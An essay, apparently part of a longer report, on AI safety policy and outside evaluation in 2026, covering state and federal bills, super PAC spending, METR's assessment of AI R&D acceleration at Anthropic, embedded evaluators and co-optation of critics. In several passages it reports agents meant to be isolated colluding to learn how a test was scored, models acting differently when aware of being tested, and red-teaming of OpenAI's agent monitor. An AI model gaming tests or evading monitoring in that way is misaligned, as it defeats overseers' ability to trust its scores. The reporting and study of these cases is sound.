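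The leading companies had published safety frameworks before any state required them to. SB 53 stops a company from quietly abandoning the practice, but the company still decides what its framework says. When Anthropic removed its promise to pause, a month after SB 53 took effect, the law required only that it publish the change and explain it. The law may even discourage ambitious promises, since breaking one can now lead to a fine.

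SB 53's fines are small. They go up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that must publish a framework. Under SB 1047, the fine for a first violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $100 million for a $1 billion training run.

The new duty to report to the government is probably more important. California's Office of Emergency Services now receives incident reports and summaries of the catastrophic risks that large developers see in models they use only internally. These are useful only if someone there can interpret them. Michael Chen, one of Ziosi's co-authors, has since joined that office, the kind of move a policy career makes possible. Ziosi and colleagues think the state still needs more capacity to evaluate models, better reporting of serious incidents and a response to recursive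 self-improvement.

The Illinois audits could change companies' behaviour more, because an auditor can find out whether a company does what its framework promises. But the audits don't start until 2028, and Kokotajlo expects AI to have taken over AI research by the end of that year.

### The money on each side

In August 2025, a month before SB 53 became law, investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among the biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

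A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that none of it is spent on elections. So the side that wants more regulation also depends heavily on a company that the rules would cover.

The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who ran for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the race, $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the networks spent on all the primaries. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

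Leading the Future's victory was strange because it replaced one supporter of AI safety with another, though other legislators may have taken it as a warning that writing an AI law can bring millions of dollars of attack advertisements. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Public First had little success either, since it spent nearly twice as much as its opponent and its candidate lost.

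In November's general election, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, the most it spent on any competitive race. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". AI super PACs spent $79 million on congressional races over the cycle. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost.

The results don't prove that the money was wasted or that voters reacted against it. Democrats did well almost everywhere, and AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, as Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Leading the Future also spent mostly in safe seats, where money can't change the winner but may earn a future legislator's goodwill. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) describes the cryptocurrency industry's use of the same tactic, which also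 makes its win rate look impressive.

Money goes to lobbying as well as elections. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* cites an estimate of $150 million for the lobbying fight over whether states may regulate AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that receives money from safety-focused donors, supports state laws because it expects them to pass much faster than federal ones.

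### The fight over state laws

Federal pre-emption means a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. A single pre-emption clause could undo SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, so the industry has a good reason to seek one.

The federal government has come close to blocking state AI laws several times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans tried to put a similar block into the annual defence bill but dropped it in December. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The White House has since argued that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

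The White House is right that a model trained in one state can cause harm in all of them, and that no state can negotiate with China. A strong national law would be better than fifty separate ones. People worried about existential risk mostly object to a weak national law that stops states from passing stronger ones.

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft AI bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could pre-empt all three state laws on frontier AI. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation considered this version better but objected, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal,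 but Requires Critical Changes*, that it still pre-empted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers nowhere to report violations.

By December Trahan had revised the bill so that it no longer overrode stronger state laws. The nonprofit's objections may have contributed, but the summer's incidents and the election may have too. The change may also have reduced support for the bill, because Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

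### Washington in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Trahan's bill as one of three serious proposals for frontier AI in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would pre-empt stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | What is distinctive |
|---|---|---|
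| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before every release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for harm, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards what people worried about existential risk want. It covers models that companies use only internally, and its regulator could in effect ban fully automated AI research. It is also the only one with a Republican backer. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of the act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would start in December 2028, which is again very late by Kokotajlo's forecast.

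Trump could veto any of these bills, but his own administration has also become much more willing to oversee AI companies. In June 2026 he signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Officials finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but still hadn't published it by October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a de facto licensing system whose scope the public didn't know. The government had already forced Anthropic to restrict two models that summer, so treating the tests as optional would be risky for a company.

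In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pledge on audits and internal controls, which Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company is to form a team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January. But the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors may also be hired a month before the standards they are supposed to check are in place.

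AI companies are also planning a standards body of their own. In July, Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led one that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they now plan to go ahead without it and hope to launch by early 2027.

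The comparison with FINRA is misleading if the government isn't involved. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which a federal agency supervises, so FINRA can put a firm out of business by expelling it. A voluntary AI body couldn't do that to a company that ignored a failed test or resigned. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers need measurement standards and that companies must be obliged to fix what the testers find, or the tests could become "a checkbox exercise". The body might still be useful if Congress later made membership compulsory, because a working organisation would already exist.

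### A government institute in London

It is easier to identify one person's contribution to Britain's AI Security Institute than to an American bill with dozens of supporters. In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". Later that month the government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce, which later became the institute, and in June it appointed Hogarth to lead it.

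When Hogarth arrived, the responsible department employed one full-time researcher in frontier AI. Within months he had recruited more from universities and AI companies, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become its research director, and Jade Leung came from OpenAI. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The US set up a similar institute at about the same time, where Paul Christiano led safety work before he joined OpenAI's board. The US institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it would enforce the limits in the SAFE AI Act.

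The British government had committed the money before it chose Hogarth, so some version of the taskforce would have existed without him. His contribution was to build a technical team that could test unreleased models, when a different chair might have run an ordinary advisory committee.

The institute can test AI models only if the companies agree. Three years after the institute's launch, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) listed the lack of a legal right to access models, and of a power to stop dangerous ones, among the gaps in British law. The report shows that good hiring can take a government institution only so far before it needs a law.

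### Whether weak laws do harm

Some people who fear extinction from AI think modest laws are worse than none. They argue that legislators who have passed one law will think they have dealt with the problem, and that rules that only large companies can afford to follow will protect those companies from competition.

The first danger is real, but its size depends on what the weak law displaces. If a weak law lowered existential risk by, say, 0.1 percentage points and a strong one by 2, the weak law would do net harm only if it cut the chance of getting the strong one by more than five percentage points. The state laws so far don't seem to have used up political will. Illinois restored the audits that California had dropped, and Congress is now considering powers to block models, a stronger measure than anything in SB 53. This fits the pattern Michael Dickens saw in historical examples.

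The objection about competition is weak against SB 53, which places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and costs them little. It is stronger against a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's, because established companies can withstand delays and pay lawyers more easily than new ones. But someone who worries about a race might accept less competition, since having more companies close to the frontier can make all of them less careful.

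A weak law does the most harm when it blocks stronger ones. LawAI called the June draft the best federal framework introduced so far, but thought Congress should not pass it as written. LawAI would have welcomed a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers as "an excellent first step".

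## Researching and evaluating from outside

The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 need auditors who understand frontier models and are free to publish results that a developer dislikes. Outside the AI companies, most people with that expertise work at universities, nonprofits and government institutes. Their work can reduce the risk from AI in three ways:

- They develop methods, such as a better way to monitor AI agents. A method helps if companies adopt it and it works on their models.
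- They produce evidence about what models can do. Evidence helps if it changes the beliefs of people who can act on it, such as officials and executives.
- They check whether what a company says is true. A check helps if the company has missed or hidden a problem and somebody can make it respond.

### Who works outside, and what they lack

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures what frontier models can do and reviews companies' claims about risk. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. Redwood Research designs safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them. University groups often work on theory or on methods they can test on small, open models. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test unreleased models when companies let them.

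Outside researchers usually can't see how a company trained its model, and few can afford large experiments. Even METR uses access and tokens provided by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and a company can withdraw the access it gives. Outsiders who find a danger also have no vote on what the company does about it.

Outside researchers can study several competing AI companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An employee of one of those companies would have been very unlikely to get access to the other three.

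### Two adoptions and a neglected warning

The safety framework is probably the outside idea that AI companies have adopted most widely. METR developed it, then Anthropic adopted it and its rivals followed. Its spread is limited evidence of benefit, because companies can rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done.

METR and Redwood spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected the system in actual use, but METR hasn't verified this. If the patches work, this is about as directly as outside research can make a system safer. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to another test of its monitoring.

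Companies were much slower to act on a warning about when to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that researchers, including METR in January 2025, had already argued that testing only the final version of a model isn't enough. A model can do serious harm inside a company long before its release. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone can't assess.

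Even so, until recently outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to work inside the companies, so it has an interest in saying this, and earlier tests might also have missed the problem. Companies hadn't entirely ignored the warning, since four of them took part in METR's early 2026 assessment of internal agents. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised outsiders employee-like access until September, after the break-in.

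### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Researchers often judge a new safety method by a benchmark, a standard set of tests that gives each model a score. If more capable models automatically score higher, a company can make its models more powerful and present the result as progress on safety. Richard Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing" in a 2024 paper of that name and tried to measure how common the problem was.

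The researchers first collected the scores of dozens of language models on tests of general abilities such as mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. They combined each model's scores into a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination that best separates the models. This score captured roughly three quarters of the variation in the ability tests. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

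Models' scores on ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, had a correlation of about 0.8 with general capability, as did scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The correlation was about −0.9 for a test of whether models lack knowledge useful for making weapons, so more capable models tended to have more of that knowledge. It was only about 0.2 for one measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Ren and colleagues concluded that many safety benchmarks largely measured general capability, and that new ones should report their correlation with it.

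A property with a high correlation can still be important. People need models to tell the truth, for example, even if larger models do so more often. But a person choosing a research project can expect ordinary commercial work to improve such a property anyway, so their own work will probably make little difference. By contrast, the weapons result suggests that without deliberate work, the problem gets worse as models improve.

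Research since then has found other reasons to distrust a good score. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint research with OpenAI in which models behaved differently when they were aware of being tested. As reinforcement learning went on, models could also increasingly favour what they thought the grader wanted over the user's instructions. A model can therefore score well because it is generally capable, because it recognises the test or, like Claude Sonnet 4.5, because it trained on something very similar.

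### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR published two important investigations in the second half of 2026. The August one was a brief study of how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in the Hugging Face break-in. METR found that agents meant to be isolated had communicated and cooperated, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. The study gave the public an account of the incident that didn't come only from the company responsible.

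The other, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up AI development. Anthropic gave METR data on its models' training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. They worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews with staff. Anthropic supplied free use of its models but paid METR nothing.

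METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate depends a good deal on the method:

| Basis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3) |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
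| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

A rate of 1.9 means that in one year Anthropic made as much progress as would previously have taken nearly two. A rate of 1.1 would mean it had barely sped up. METR gives two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when other developers are included. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

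METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training is not the cause. But it found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. The finding is about scores on well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work may be slower.

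Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to the assessment five days later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, bringing forward their forecasts of when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. The earliest of their previous medians, Daniel Kokotajlo's, was the end of 2028. All of them now think a company will probably reach that point in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development.

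People disagree about how much the assessment added to what was already public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) made only minor changes to his forecast, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same thing. He was surprised that so many others, including METR, were surprised. But a company that wants investors or new laws has reasons to exaggerate its progress, and an outsider with access to its data can give people better reason to believe its claims.

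### How METR judged Anthropic's own report

Anthropic had already published its own account of the acceleration in August. In the public version, as recounted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

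The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about that point. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a model crosses it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the project, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

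METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but says those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review appeared, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR may have influenced the timing, but Anthropic had already told investors that it might be about to meet the threshold.

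METR had criticised an earlier report, from February 2026, more severely. In it, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, partly based on a survey of how its staff used them. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and too vague to support a strong conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests.

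METR expected Anthropic to revise both that report and a separate one on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) reviewed the February and March versions of the sabotage report. Improving a report's reasoning helps if managers would have trusted the model too much after reading the weaker version, but it doesn't by itself make the model safer.

These reviews work best when the company cooperates. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both redacted and unredacted drafts. At the time, METR acknowledged that its practices would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review.

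### The evidence nobody else can see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but it says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". They covered estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of bottlenecks that might slow research. So the public learned that progress had sped up but saw little of the evidence on whether it would keep speeding up.

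A detailed account of what makes Anthropic fast might show rivals how to catch up, so someone who fears a race has reason to redact it. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check midway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion about how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. A check like this could have shown within months that OpenAI's Superalignment team wasn't getting the computing power it had been promised.

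On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons business committee, asked for the unredacted report. Anthropic refused a week later. White (2026), writing for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make them hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied that day in a letter of the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

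Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is a weak argument against Byrne's second request. A parliamentary committee doesn't train AI models, so giving it a confidential copy could accelerate other developers only if the copy leaked. If legislators can't see the evidence, everyone has to rely on METR's judgement, and METR itself notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

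### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei and Altman promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access, but Musk and Hassabis did not. The White House pledge requires only an external auditor, who could have much less access.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face. One of its conditions for independence is that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

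A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
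| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

The nonprofit Transluce will get narrower access to OpenAI than Altman promised. Transluce warns in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and the unedited text of the models' reasoning. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce can report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

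Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to OpenAI employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

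An employee with a serious worry is unlikely to share it if the company has to know about the conversation first. Employees are also most likely to know which records an evaluator should ask for, so this restriction could matter more than a limit on the number of models.

The evaluators can't publish everything they find either. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

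Transluce accepted a stricter limit and can't publish any results about internal-only models. Those may be the models that matter most, because a company usually uses its newest and most capable systems internally before releasing them. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but still part of the organisation Transluce is examining.

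### Is it free labour?

METR and Transluce accept no payment for their assessments. Payment would make them less independent, but some people object that they are doing the companies' work for free, since a company that fixes the flaws they find gets a more reliable product to sell. The amount of work is small, though. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about half a year of one person's time, and Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees.

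The objection is stronger when a company can cite an outside review as evidence of its caution while keeping the most worrying results private. An evaluator can reduce that danger by insisting on the right to describe every limit on its work, as METR, Apollo and Transluce have done. It can also refuse to take part if the limits are too strict.

Researchers who develop methods argue instead that a published method can reach every developer. Suppose five companies are equally likely to cause a catastrophe, and a new safeguard would cut the risk from any company that adopts it by 10%. An employee has a 50% chance of persuading their own company to adopt the safeguard, which the company would then keep secret. That lowers the total risk by 1% on average. An outsider who publishes the safeguard has only a 15% chance of persuading each company, but lowers the total risk by 1.5% on average.

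An employee who is allowed to publish does better than either. With a 50% chance at their own company and 15% at each of the other four, they would lower the total risk by 2.2%. Someone with offers from a company and a nonprofit should therefore ask what they could publish in each job, and get the company's answer in writing.

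## How critics are absorbed

Even if a written agreement protects a researcher's right to criticise a company, the researcher may stop wanting to. Someone who joins a company to change it may come to share its views, and an outsider who depends on it for data or money may start to soften their criticism. Sociologists call this co-optation, the absorption of critics into an institution in a way that weakens their challenge to it. It can happen without anyone planning it, and the critics themselves may not notice.

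### Power and the appearance of power

Philip Selznick made the idea famous in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government agency that supplied electricity and promised local people a say in its decisions. According to *Dusty Books?* (Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer, 2018), powerful outside interests pressured the agency, it brought them into its leadership, and they turned it away from its original goals.

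Selznick called this informal co-optation, because the outsiders got real power. In formal co-optation, outsiders get the public symbols of authority and a share of the administrative work, but no power. He thought real power-sharing tends to happen quietly, because giving in to pressure makes an institution look bad. Formal co-optation happens in public because its purpose is to make the institution look legitimate.

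If he was right, a well-publicised appointment or promise is weak evidence that safety people have power. OpenAI, for example, promised its Superalignment team computing power and broke the promise. Paul Christiano's seat on OpenAI's board is an exception, because it is public and comes with a vote. The Tennessee case also shows that absorption can change the institution more than it changes the outsiders. People who take safety jobs at AI companies hope to change those companies in a similar way, but for a better purpose.

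Later researchers have applied the term to ideas as well as people. *How organizational research can avoid the pitfalls of a co-optation perspective*, a study of gender equality work in Austrian universities, cites a definition in which opponents adopt the content of a movement's language but subvert its intent. A company that published a safety framework and rewrote it whenever it became inconvenient would fit this definition. But the study also warns that seeing co-optation everywhere causes problems. If every compromise counts as co-optation, a movement can succeed only by getting everything it asked for.

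### Acceptance without results

William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) offers a way to tell a useful compromise from an empty one. Gamson studied 53 American groups that challenged the established order between 1800 and 1945. He asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate spokesman, and whether the people it represented gained anything new (Giugni 1994, *The outcomes of social movements*).

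| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents accept the group | Full response | Co-optation |
| Opponents don't accept the group | Pre-emption | Collapse |

In *What Works?*, Fuller (2005) reports that about 49% of the groups won most or all of the advantages they wanted. Groups did better if they had a single issue, a centralised organisation and no serious internal splits. They did worse if they wanted to displace their opponents. For example, labour groups that sought concessions from employers had some success, while those that wanted workers to take over the companies failed.

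Other researchers have disputed some of these results. Jack Goldstone reanalysed the data in 1980 and found that a group's organisation and tactics had no effect on its success, which depended instead on broad national crises. In a 1992 reanalysis, internal splits and attempts to displace opponents were again found to hurt a group's chances. Gamson's sample was small and included many trade unions, so it is weak evidence about campaigns on AI. Giugni points out that Gamson hardly used his four categories in the statistical analysis, so we can't learn much from the study about what makes co-optation likely.

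The categories are still useful. People worried about AI have gained a great deal of acceptance since 2023. Chief executives sign their statements and invite them onto boards, and evaluators have desks inside Anthropic. New advantages would include more computing power for safety research, a binding law or a delayed training run. By this standard, the Superalignment team was co-opted, and California's SB 53 was a modest gain.

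In pre-emption, opponents make the change a group demanded but refuse to deal with the group. This frustrates a group that wants recognition, but someone who only wants to prevent extinction should be happy if a company adopts their safeguard, even if the company never speaks to them.

### Absorbed or persuaded?

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance of catastrophe, joins a frontier AI company, and two years later thinks it's 10%. She may have seen good evidence that alignment is easier than she thought, or she may have changed her mind because her friends, salary and reputation now depend on the company. Outsiders can't tell which happened, and she may not be able to either.

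When a critic joins an AI company and becomes less worried, some evidence would help show whether she was persuaded or the job influenced her. Persuasion is more likely if she wrote down before joining what would change her mind and then saw it, or if her new argument convinces informed people who have nothing to gain from it. If her worry returns soon after she leaves, when she has learned nothing new about AI, the job was probably influencing her.

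A survey could also compare recruits with similar outside researchers who have read the same papers. If 40% of recruits became much less worried within two years, compared with 30% of the outside researchers, the job could account for about ten percentage points. Even this difference would be hard to interpret, because recruits also see confidential evidence, and some of it might be a good reason to worry less.

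A company can absorb critics without changing their beliefs. The public evidence doesn't suggest that working at Anthropic reliably makes people complacent. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, for example, publicly backed Jacob Coxon's warning while working there. But an employee who thinks the work may kill everyone, and says so, but never slows it down or leaves has given up most of the belief's practical effect. What worried employees have asked for and got is therefore more informative than their estimates of existential risk.

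### Pay and equity

Equity gives employees a reason to want their company to succeed. When Joe Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, a reader asked why he was comfortable taking equity, given that his judgement of Claude might affect whether the company should release it. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real, but that he planned to accept the equity anyway, partly to donate some of it and partly for his own security, his family and the freedom to choose later work. He said he might give it up if his role or his view of the risks changed.

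Another Anthropic employee doubted that his equity affected his decisions much. He said he had argued internally for things that would cost the company money and couldn't remember ever thinking about his shares while doing so. A reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed, but thought that his friends, his secure and high-status job, and the pleasure of having inside knowledge influenced him much more than his shares did.

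Owning equity can occasionally make an employee's warning more persuasive. If she tells colleagues that a delay will cost her as much as it costs them, she is plainly not speaking out of self-interest. This works best inside the company, because outsiders often can't tell which policy would help the share price, and many of them think that talk of extinction is itself good for business.

### Access and funders

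An evaluator that needs continued access to a company's models has a reason to soften its criticism. METR has acknowledged that it could lose access if it criticises redactions. But dependence doesn't always prevent criticism. Ryan Greenblatt had collaborated with Anthropic on research when he criticised its May 2025 change to the protection of model weights, saying it might be a significant reduction in the required security.

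Money can have a similar effect even when nobody asks for a favour. In December 2024 the research group Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI announced a record score on it at the same time. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and many of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known who was paying. Epoch said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that it should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch kept some back for its own checks. This doesn't show that the score was false, but Epoch had given up the right to disclose information people needed to judge it.

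Safety nonprofits have many ties to Anthropic in particular:

- Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute.
- Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor, has been the main funder of Open Philanthropy, one of the largest sources of money for AI safety.
- Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, joined the company himself in 2025.
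- Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, as Fortune reported in October 2026.

Employees' donations may matter as much as the founders'. According to one employee, Anthropic matches equity donations three to one for relatively early staff, on up to half of their holding, and one to one for later staff, on up to a quarter. An early employee with $10 million of equity could therefore send $20 million to charity, $5 million of her own and $15 million from the company.

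A pledge like this reduces the employee's personal gain but not her reason to want a high share price. Suppose that a long pause would cut the share price by 10%, and that the company's match is also in shares. She would lose $0.5 million on the half she keeps, while her charities would lose $2 million. Someone who cares a lot about those charities has a stronger reason to oppose the pause than someone who only wants money for herself.

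The nonprofits she might support have a similar problem if they expect much of their future income to come from Anthropic's staff, because they then have a reason to avoid making enemies there. This doesn't prove that any donor has asked for silence, and the Future of Life Institute still campaigns to prohibit what Anthropic hopes to build.

### Hiring, promotion and friendship

A company can lose its critics without changing anyone's mind if it hires and promotes people who agree with its plans. This is hard to prove in a particular case because there is usually another explanation. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. He says he had shared a harmless planning document, and that the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.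 Whichever account is right, colleagues who heard his version had a reason to be careful about writing to the board.

Friendship is a gentler way of absorbing critics. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he lived in the same house as Dario Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. People who take the same unusual danger seriously naturally become friends, and the disclosure was franker than most, but it must be harder to conclude that a company should stop when its leaders are family.

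A company can also define its shared identity against a rival. The journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei regularly used the phrases "unlike Sam" and "unlike OpenAI" in company meetings. Employees who compare Anthropic with OpenAI will usually be reassured, even in a year when both become less careful. They would be applying a stricter standard if they compared Anthropic with its own promises.

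### Have Anthropic's leaders gone back on their word?

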